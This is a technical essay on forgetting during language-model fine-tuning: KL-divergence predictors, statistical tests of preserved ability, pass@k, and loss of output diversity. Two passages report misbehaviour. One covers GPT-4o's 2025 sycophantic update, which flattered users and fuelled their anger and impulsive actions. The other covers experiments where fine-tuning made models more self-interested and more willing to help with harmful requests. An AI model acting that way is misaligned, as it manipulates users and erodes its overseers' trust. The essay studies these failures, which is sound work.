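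This is encouraging for distributional methods. The closest labels keep the base model's proportions among the correct digits, so they come from the pointwise target described earlier. One can also compute the predictor on the training prompts, without access to old tasks. However, the network was originally trained on digit labels chosen at random among those of the right parity. The closest labels were nearly the same as these, so it is not surprising that training on them did little harm.

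The direction of the KL divergence matters more under a strict rule than in the toy task. Raising the share of sports biographies from 17.5% to 99%, with nothing else changed, gives a D(base ‖ new) of 3.3 nats and a D(new ‖ base) of 1.7 nats. Distributional methods choose the target that minimises D(new ‖ base), but the best predictor of forgetting in *RL's Razor* was D(base ‖ new).

### Why a good fit does not clear a single run

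An R² of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error in predicting one run's loss is about 54% (√0.29) of the standard deviation across runs. If that standard deviation is five points, the prediction will typically be off by 2.7 points, and a model with a predicted loss of one point could well lose four.

A common cause may also explain the correlation. A high learning rate moves a model further from the base model and damages other skills, so divergence and forgetting would be correlated even if divergence did no harm. The experiment with the closest labels is better evidence that divergence causes forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues ran it only on the toy task.

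Their language models were also trained without a KL penalty, so divergence from the base model indicated how much training had changed the network. A KL penalty limits divergence directly. It can keep the answers to the training prompts from changing while the shared weights, and therefore the answers to other prompts, continue to change.

### On-policy data and the two directions of KL

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they attribute this to on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates itself during training. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and tested each on the other tasks plus mathematics and safety. On the puzzle, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised the eight-billion-parameter Llama's score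 by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on the other tests by 36.4. GRPO raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tests.

The GRPO training included a KL penalty, but removing it changed little, except when the Llama models learned to follow instructions. When the training data was generated mattered more. A model that generated answers once, before training, and then learned from the correct ones still forgot a lot, but it forgot little or nothing if it generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

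The failure of supervised training on answers generated in advance matters for distributional methods, because the base model's correct answers are a sample from the pointwise target. In the toy task, training on such answers caused the least forgetting. But when the one-billion-parameter Llama was trained this way on general knowledge, its scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. The target was close to the base model, but the trained model was not, with a measured KL of 39.3. A lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain on the new task. A target close to the base model therefore does not guarantee that a model trained on a finite sample from it will also be close. The attempt to teach GPT-2 the word "amazing" from 4,100 texts had already suggested this.

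The two papers apply the terms forward and reverse KL to different pairs of distributions, which is why they seem to disagree. Shenfeld and colleagues measure forward KL from the base model to the trained one, so a small value means the model has changed little. Chen and colleagues compare the model with an ideal distribution for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL between these two, D(ideal ‖ model), and reinforcement learning minimises the reverse. A model can therefore forget a great deal while minimising a forward KL, if that KL covers only new data.

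Suppose three quarters of a model's outputs are of an old kind and one quarter are of a new kind, and the training data contain only the new kind. If the model's new outputs already match the data, the forward KL, D(data ‖ model), is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. It reaches zero only if the model stops producing the old kind entirely. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves this for a mixture of two distributions. DPG also minimises a forward KL, but its target is a reweighted copy of the base model. That target still contains the old outputs unless a rule excludes them, so minimising the forward KL preserves them.

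Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the model is a single bell curve that has to move, training with reverse KL loses 0.70 of its overlap with the old curve, compared with 0.64 for forward KL. If the model has two bell curves, forward KL loses 0.12 and reverse KL almost nothing, because it can move one curve and leave the other in place. Reverse KL also causes forgetting when the new task lies further away. The simulation is only a loose analogy for a model that learns stories and forgets algebra, because it puts old and new outputs in a single distribution, whereas most of an assistant's old skills concern other prompts.

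### Attempts to confirm the predictor

Chen and colleagues also tested whether forgetting correlates with D(base ‖ new), which they estimated from 100 examples of the new task. The correlation was only 0.52 across 18 runs with two small models, partly because divergences were far larger on the puzzle than on the other tasks. The correlations within each task, calculated from their published figures, are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90, with six runs per task.

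These higher values mostly reflect the gap between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. In four of six comparisons between the two kinds of supervised training, the model with the larger divergence forgot less. No single threshold for a safe divergence could fit both a Qwen model that lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 and a Llama model, trained by GRPO on the puzzle, that lost nothing at a KL of 70.6.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models on documents instead of tasks. They correlated the KL on the training documents with declines in mathematics and instruction following, with six models per correlation. On invented news articles, all four correlations were positive but modest, from 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Six models are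 too few to estimate a correlation well, and the biomedical training caused less forgetting, so there was less to predict. But three negative values would be very unlikely if the relation were as strong as in *RL's Razor*.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a direct counterexample. They trained the same Qwen model, also on science questions, and reinforcement learning preserved more of its old skills than supervised training did, despite a larger D(base ‖ new). They suggest that preserved internal circuits explain this, because 68% of the attention heads important in the base model remained important after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised training. However, they measured KL on the old tasks rather than the new one and give no values for it. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised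 model, so the comparison differs from the one in *RL's Razor*.

KL on the old tasks ought to be the more direct measure. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) derives an exact relation for it. If the old model's predictions match the true distribution of answers, the rise in its average loss on an old task is

average of ln( p_old(x)/p_new(x) ) over answers from p_old = D(old ‖ new)

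But this loss is the cross-entropy, which also rises when a model gives the same correct answer in different words. Accuracy can stay the same in that case, which may explain how a model with a larger KL can keep more of its skills.

On-policy data has not proved a sufficient explanation either. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees extra feedback and teaches the original token by token. The training text was on-policy, but training on four tasks in a row lowered the model's tool-use score from 48.9% to 9.9%. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. Self-distillation also moved the weights and responses further from the starting model than GRPO did, so this result fits the closeness explanation better than the on-policy one. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that on-policy training prevented forgetting in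 robot models only when combined with a large pretrained model and low-rank adapters.

Yet a single measure of distance from the base model can fail to predict forgetting when the training data comes from different sources. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares two models that drifted almost equally far, 0.01093 and 0.01092 by a measure other than KL. One kept 83% of its earlier performance, while the other, trained on-policy, kept 95%. The experiment was small.

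### Which skills go first

Divergence on the new task is a single number, so it can't show which abilities are at risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly removed whatever the model had learned last. After training on the news articles, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 49.9% to 24.5% in mathematics, which its instruction training had improved greatly. It fell only from 30.3% to 28.4% on graduate-level science questions, which that training had barely affected. Across seven benchmarks, the gain from instruction training and the later loss correlated at 0.83 for this model and between 0.56 and 0.98 for three others. Both are measured from the score after instruction training, so chance errors in that score inflate the correlation somewhat, but they can't explain a drop of 25 points.

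Familiarity also seems to matter. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model forgot about four times less of the content that was already familiar after pretraining than of unfamiliar content, even when it had later learned both equally well. Wang and colleagues found the largest losses on tasks at an intermediate distance from the training task, near enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit. If the same is true of training on the lawyer stories, the model may lose more of its ability to write biographies than to do algebra.

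Other work attributes the damage to particular tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes it mainly to tokens where the model confidently predicts something other than the training text. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that even correct examples can cause forgetting, because the model also learns their style. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) attributes forgetting to the output weights of tokens that are missing from the new data. Its change to training reduced the average drop in score on five tasks from 3.21 points to 0.52 in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. These explanations could all be partly right, but none has been tested as broadly as KL.

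### What an average KL conceals

A low mean divergence per token can include a large change at one important token. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem has 200 tokens and a mean divergence of 0.01 nats per token, or 2 nats in total. Every token may have shifted slightly, or 199 tokens may be unchanged while the probability of the right choice at the decisive digit has fallen from 95% to 10%, which gives a D(base ‖ new) of 1.99 nats. In the second case, the model nearly always gets the answer wrong. Smith and colleagues' figure of less than 0.01 nats per token for Gemma's stories therefore doesn't rule out large changes at a few tokens.

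Averages over prompts have the same weakness. If training ruins the answers to one prompt in 1,000, with a divergence of 5 nats on each, the mean rises by only 0.005 nats. A sample of 100 prompts, the number Chen and colleagues used, has a 37% chance of missing a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of all requests, and the mean doesn't reflect damage to any kind of prompt the sample leaves out.

A large divergence can also be harmless. If a model starts every answer with a greeting that the base model used once in 1,000 answers, D(new ‖ base) is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but the model may still do mathematics as well as before. KL is more useful for choosing between similar runs, which are likely to change style in similar ways, than for deciding whether a particular model is safe to use.

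### Other ways to limit forgetting

Padmanabhan and colleagues compared several remedies on the news articles. The table gives percentages for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The last row shows ordinary fine-tuning with a learning rate chosen to limit the losses.

| | 7B: new facts | 7B: mathematics | 7B: instructions | 3B: new facts | 3B: mathematics | 3B: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 49.9 | 80.7 | 26.4 | 37.2 | 72.7 |
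| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 24.5 | 65.8 | 44.6 | 23.9 | 64.4 |
| With a KL penalty | 40.1 | 27.6 | 69.8 | 37.4 | 36.2 | 70.0 |
| With a low-rank adapter | 35.6 | 43.5 | 75.9 | 45.0 | 36.3 | 68.5 |
| Adjusted learning rate | 36.3 | 45.2 | 76.7 | 38.5 | 32.7 | 69.7 |

The KL penalty preserved the smaller model's mathematical ability but hardly helped the larger model. The low-rank adapter did better in mathematics, though the larger model learned fewer new facts with it. For the larger model, adjusting the learning rate worked about as well as using the adapter, so comparing remedies at a single learning rate can be misleading.

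Using an adapter does not guarantee less forgetting, either. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that an adapter on a 205-million-parameter model learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

Marek and colleagues had more success with replay, which mixes old material into the new training. The original data are often unavailable, but a language model can generate a substitute. A one-billion-parameter Llama, given only the marker that opens a text, produced articles, stories and code resembling its pretraining data. The researchers then trained it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and penalised D(base ‖ new) on the generated texts. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on another model's pretraining data made forgetting worse, probably because the model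 then had to learn that data as well.

The penalty may have worked here and not for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen because of the text it was applied to. A penalty on the new documents restrains the model only on those documents, whereas a penalty on varied old text covers many more of its skills. Smith and colleagues apply theirs only to the story prompts, so a natural extension would be to add general text generated by Gemma.

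*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also favours combining replay with a KL penalty. In models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, replaying text similar to the original data with a weak penalty reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new task as well as they did with an ordinary adapter. A penalty ten times as strong almost eliminated forgetting but slightly slowed learning.

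Replay can't create spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a network with only six million parameters on 100 billion tokens, which left it with little spare capacity. After that, its Spanish could improve only if its English got somewhat worse, even with the penalty. Changing the share of women lawyers probably requires much less new information than learning a language, so capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

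One can also average the old and new weights after training:

weights = (1 − w) · old + w · new

With w between 0 and 1, this undoes part of the change, which may restore some lost skills without further training but also reverses part of the correction. Suppose fine-tuning raised the share of women from 7.4% to 50%, and the log-odds of a woman changed in proportion to w. Halfway between the two models, the share would be 22%. As with steering strength, each choice of w requires a new measurement.

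## What tests of preserved performance show and miss

Since KL divergence is an unreliable guide to forgetting, anyone who claims that a model has kept its abilities has to test them. The papers that introduced methods for controlling a prevalence used six kinds of test:

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the base model | How far the output probabilities have moved on the task's prompts | Changes on all other prompts |
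| Repetition | How often outputs reuse the same wording | The same content in different words |
| Overlap with references | Wording shared with human-written answers | Errors that affect only a word or two |
| Image quality | Statistics of generated images compared with those of real ones | Which images are faulty, and why |
| Inspection of examples | What a reader notices in a handful of outputs | Faults in a few per cent of outputs |
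| Unrelated benchmarks | Scores on tasks outside the training | Abilities that none of the benchmarks covers |

Only the benchmarks test anything beyond the training task.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Finding no statistically significant difference between a model's scores before and after training does not show that an ability survived, though researchers often conclude that it did. In a significance test, they assume that nothing changed and reject that assumption only if the data would then be very surprising. With few questions, hardly any result is surprising enough. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's true accuracy from 70% to 60%. A comparison of two independent runs with 100 questions each would miss this loss about two times in three. A researcher who wants to find no difference can therefore make that result more likely by using a small test.

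A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. *Beyond Point Estimates*, a 2026 paper on evaluating predictive models, describes it for a new model and a reference model tested on the same data:

1. Choose a margin, the largest loss that would not matter in practice.
2. Assume that the new model is worse than the old one by at least this margin.
3. Estimate the difference in score and its confidence interval.
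4. Reject the assumption only if the whole interval lies above the margin. With a margin of two points, for example, the interval must exclude every loss of two points or more.

Researchers have to fix the margin before anyone sees the results, because otherwise they could choose one wide enough for the model to pass. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two points for accuracy and advises a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences.

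A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' scores on Korean and English versions of the same puzzles. Four models showed a significant difference, but it was at most 4.8 points, well within the paper's ten-point margin. Ten points would be a very generous margin for a claim that fine-tuning preserved an ability.

### How many questions are enough?

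Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. If we treat the runs before and after fine-tuning as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is

± 1.96 · √( 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1000 ) = ± 4.0 points

This ignores the fact that both models can answer the same questions. In a paired comparison, each question counts as −1 if the model lost the right answer, +1 if it gained it and 0 otherwise. If 10% of the answers flip between right and wrong, with about as many gains as losses, the interval is

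± 1.96 · √( 0.10 / 1000 ) = ± 2.0 points

Suppose the model loses 55 right answers and gains 45, so its score falls from 70% to 69%. The unpaired interval for the change runs from a loss of five points to a gain of three, and the paired interval runs from a loss of three to a gain of one. Both intervals include zero, so the drop is not significant, but both also include losses of more than two points, so neither shows that performance was preserved to within two points.

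Even a model with no true loss would pass that test only about half the time, because with an interval of ±2 points, any measured drop means failure. Giving it an 80% chance of passing takes about 2,000 questions with pairing and 8,200 without. With a margin of one point, the paired test needs about 7,800.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues measured a 2.4-point drop in instruction following on about 500 prompts. The unpaired interval for that change runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of 3.5.

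The 10% flip rate is an assumption and is probably too low for unrelated models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. At 70% accuracy and 1,000 questions, that variance gives an interval of ±2.8 points. Two versions of the same model should agree more often than these pairs typically do.

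Wang separates two sources of chance variation. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers when asked the same question again, and data noise comes from a benchmark containing only some of the questions it could have contained. Averaging several answers per question reduces only prediction noise, but this can help a lot when the models are closely related. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 software problems, prediction noise was about six times as large as data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together lowered the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between two and four. Researchers who repeat a test on the same questions and report the spread of the scores leave out data noise.

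Similar questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends standard errors that account for clusters of related questions. It also recommends using paired differences. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked 30 questions in six wordings each and treated all six wordings of a question as one unit. If a model always answered the six wordings alike, the 180 answers would provide no more information than 30.

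### Equal scores, different answers

The paired comparison depends on how many answers flip, which a benchmark score doesn't show. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested models compressed by storing their weights with less precision. Across seven tasks and six compression schemes, accuracy stayed within two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

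A model's accuracy can fall only slightly even when many of its answers change. Its wrong answers tend to change more often than its right ones, because their lead in probability over the next option is usually smaller. This makes up for much of the loss of right answers, even though a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to another wrong one. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the lead averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Under one four-bit scheme, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed. If its accuracy were 60%, it would lose the right answer on 3.0% of all questions and change its wrong answer on 5.3%. Slightly more than a third of those changed wrong answers would become right, so the score would fall by only about one point.

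Any changed answer is a failure in compression, which is meant to preserve them all, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change some outputs without affecting answers to unrelated questions. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* argues that knowledge is not interchangeable, since learning one president's name doesn't make up for forgetting another's. It tested almost 30 combinations of model and training and found that forgetting was generally low to moderate but higher for culture and factual knowledge, while mathematics and logic often improved.

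Some flips are only guesses that turned out differently. The same paper subtracts an estimate of these, assuming that a model either reliably gets a question right or picks an option at random. With four options and 70% accuracy, such a model reliably gets 60% of the questions right and guesses another 10% correctly. The paper's formula multiplies this 10% by the 30% error rate after training, so it attributes losses on 3% of the questions to chance. This correction can be too small or too large. If the model reliably gets the same questions right before and after training and makes new guesses on the rest, three quarters of the lucky guesses will be wrong the second time, so chance causes losses on 7.5% of the questions. If the model always repeats its guesses, chance causes no losses.

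A more direct check is to run the base model twice and count how many of its answers change. Kaplan calls this a null test. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on compressing small models, does something similar by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes. Kaplan cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over time in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. If a base model changes 8% of its answers between two runs and the fine-tuned model differs from it on 10%, most of those differences are probably noise.

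*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models had solved up to 25% of a benchmark's questions at some point in training but got them wrong at the end. The same caution applies here, because chance can produce this pattern without any forgetting. A model with a constant 50% chance of answering a question correctly would solve it at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time, but would still fail the last attempt half the time.

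A test may also mark an answer wrong because of its format. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting*, some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, and others gave a number instead of the letter of an option. The scoring program could then count an answer as forgotten even though the model could still produce it. The format error still matters to a user who needs the right format, but more training on facts wouldn't fix it.

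### From divergence to changed decisions

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured how often a model's most probable next token changes at a given distance from the original, using 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The share of changed tokens was close to the total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. It grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, so halving the changes requires cutting the divergence to about a quarter.

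The factor that multiplies the square root ranged from 0.13 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text. At 0.01 nats per token, the most probable token therefore changes at between 1.3% and 5.7% of positions. This variation makes total variation a better measure for comparing results from different models or texts. These figures come from changing token probabilities in roughly random directions. Fine-tuning changes them in a particular direction, so the same conversion may not hold. A changed token also doesn't always change the answer, since the model may have chosen a synonym.

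### Abilities that the usual tests leave out

Paired answers and large samples can't reveal losses in abilities that the benchmarks don't test. In *CapTrack*, after an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data, its scores rose by 0.4% on a general knowledge test and 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. None of the 13 earlier studies of forgetting that *CapTrack* lists had tested tool use, long documents or multi-turn conversations.

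Kaplan looked for changes in behaviour instead of knowledge. He fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of which was subtly harmful, and tested whether they sought more resources for themselves, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. Training on the harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. An overall score would not have shown the change, because it affected only some kinds of behaviour.

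The results also depended on the test settings. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, which is the default, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A team that tested only the default setting could have concluded that training had changed nothing, even though users who turned reasoning off to save money would get worse answers.

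Kaplan argues that an imperfect AI judge can still be used to compare a model before and after training, because the judge's errors cancel if they are the same both times. But Fiedler's results on biology questions suggest that the errors may not be the same.

Testing more abilities makes a model that has lost nothing less likely to pass every test. Suppose a study sets a two-point margin for each of 20 abilities and uses 2,000 questions for each. Such a model would have an 80% chance of passing any one test but only about a 1% chance of passing all 20, if chance errors are independent. Raising the chance of passing all 20 to 80% takes about 4,500 questions per ability, or 90,000 in total, compared with about 19,300 in the entire *CapTrack* suite.

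Summary scores can also show a decline when the model has not changed. *InstructReplay* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, reports the average decline over five benchmarks and the largest single decline. Reporting the largest is good practice because an average can hide one serious loss. But the average counts every gain as zero, so chance alone makes it positive. If each difference has a standard error of two points, an unchanged model will show an average decline of 0.8 points and a largest decline of 2.3. Here too, a second run of the base model would show how much decline to expect from noise.

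### What pass@k measures

Benchmarks that allow several attempts seem to offer a way to check that a model has kept its variety. If a model has narrowed to a single approach, one might think, extra attempts should help it less. But if p is the probability that one attempt at a problem is correct, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and nothing else about the answers enters the formula. Suppose two models each solve a problem in half of their attempts. One always writes the same correct proof and the other writes ten different ones. Both have a pass@8 of 99.6%.

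Pass@k does fall if p drops to nearly zero on some problems, so the decline in pass@256 in the Lean experiment showed that GRPO had made some problems practically unsolvable for the model. But on problems that a model still solves fairly often, pass@k with a large k changes little even when reliability drops a lot. If p falls from 50% to 30%, pass@8 falls only from 99.6% to 94.2%, and pass@32 stays above 99.99%.

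Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, a workshop paper, tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that they trained on school mathematics. Some runs used GRPO without a KL penalty. Others used rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), in which the model writes eight solutions to each problem and then learns from the shortest correct one. A variant of RFT added a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. There were three runs of each kind, tested on 100 new problems with 32 attempts at each:

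| | GRPO | RFT | RFT with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy (nats) | −0.055 | +0.028 | +0.032 |
| Change in different answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 | +0.52 |
| Pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| Pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% | 96.7% |

GRPO made the output less varied and RFT made it more varied in every run, but pass@8 and pass@32 were nearly the same. This doesn't prove that they were equal, because Rath and colleagues calculated that the test could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

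The number of different answers is also a poor measure of useful variety here, because each problem has only one correct answer. A model that makes more mistakes will tend to give more different answers. Rath and colleagues therefore compared only the correct solutions, measuring the share of three-word sequences that were unique. This share was about 15% lower for GRPO, and 14% lower after they cut all the solutions to the same length. So there was a real difference in variety, though this part of the evidence comes from two runs of each kind. The measure concerns wording, and two differently worded solutions may use the same method.

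It is also unclear whether GRPO generally narrows a model's output. Rath and colleagues cite work by Jeonghye Kim and others in which GRPO raised token entropy in two larger models. Rath and colleagues' argument about pass@k doesn't depend on whether GRPO narrows output, because the pass@k formula leaves out variety.

### Comparing with the starting checkpoint

On 100 of the hardest problems from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the starting checkpoint for all the runs scored higher than every trained model at every number of attempts. Both versions of RFT were 3 to 3.5 points below it at one, two and four attempts, and these losses were statistically significant. The KL penalty did not prevent them, presumably because it applied only to the easier training problems. GRPO beat both versions of RFT at one and two attempts, which would look like an improvement if the comparison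 left out the starting checkpoint.

GRPO's score was not significantly different from the starting checkpoint's, but the estimated drop grew from 0.7 points with one attempt to 3.7 with sixteen. The test had only 100 problems, so a loss of several points remains possible, and the lack of a significant difference is again weak evidence that performance was preserved. On easier problems from the same benchmark, GRPO scored about three points higher than the starting checkpoint.

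The experiment covers one small model, and GRPO and RFT differ in several ways, so it can't show which feature of the training caused the losses. But it shows why comparing two trained models with each other is not enough.

### Where post-training loses variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked output diversity through the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. They used 13 saved versions of Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers published the intermediate stages. The Think versions learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models. The Instruct versions started from the first Think model and learned from more varied sources. Both then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero versions were trained with reinforcement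 learning directly from the raw model.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, summaries and stories. Their main measure was the average difference in meaning between outputs, computed from numerical representations of the texts. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the raw model's variety:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
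|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The same sequence of methods removed variety at different stages, depending on the training data. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss in the Think model to its two sources of examples. The Instruct model regained some variety when trained on broader data, which fits this explanation, but the data also differed in other ways. Reinforcement learning alone removed little variety, even without a KL penalty, but the RL-Zero models trained this way were much less accurate, scoring 50–61% on school mathematics against 93% for Think.

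Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct outputs only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57–64% on mathematics and less than 10% on one programming test. A fall in overall variety can therefore mean that a model produces fewer errors, fewer good alternatives, or both.

In stories, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the models were using different words for much the same content. Self-BLEU and similar measures of repetition could easily have missed this loss. Comparing single stories would not have revealed it either, because an AI judge preferred the final models' stories to the raw model's more than 97% of the time.

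Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the raw model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all alike and already mostly right. Turning off Think's reasoning lowered its accuracy without restoring variety.

These are much larger changes than correcting the share of women in a set of stories, so they don't show that such a correction would make a model's output less varied. But if the base model is an assistant such as Gemma-2-9B-IT, it has already been through similar training, and an intervention that perfectly preserves its current variety won't restore any variety that training removed.

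### The sycophancy rollback at OpenAI

Extensive testing before a release can miss a change in a model's general behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

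OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check on a new model. Benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in the release process, and it gave more weight to the positive user trial than to the testers' impressions.

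The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training did. If users rate agreeable answers higher, training on ratings makes the model more agreeable, and this appears as an improvement in a trial that measures ratings. The same problem can arise when researchers fine-tune a model with a gender detector and check the result with that detector.

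OpenAI published no figures for how often the model flattered people before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was or how big a sample would have detected it. Many sycophantic replies are faulty on their own, unlike a story about a male lawyer. But a single supportive reply may be appropriate, and it takes many conversations to establish that a model has become too agreeable. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, but it acknowledged that its tests would not catch everything.

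### What a convincing claim would report

A claim that an intervention changed a model's statistics and preserved its abilities would need to report at least the following:

1. **The target and the result.** The report should give the prevalence before and after, with its uncertainty, for the same model and settings as the tests of ability. An unchanged model would pass every test of preservation.
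2. **The starting checkpoint as the control.** It should answer the same questions with the same prompts, sampling settings and grader, and do so twice, to show how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
3. **A list of abilities and margins, fixed in advance.** The list should include tasks close to the training task as well as distant ones, and settings that users can change, such as reasoning.
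4. **The paired difference for each ability, with its interval.** Readers can then see the largest loss that the data allow, even if the average is unchanged.
5. **Right answers lost and gained, counted separately.** This requires no extra testing, because the paired comparison already uses these counts.
6. **Variety among good outputs.** The measure should cover meaning as well as wording, with equal numbers of outputs from both models.
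7. **Several training runs, if the claim is about a method.** One run is enough to describe a particular model, but another run of the same method may forget more.
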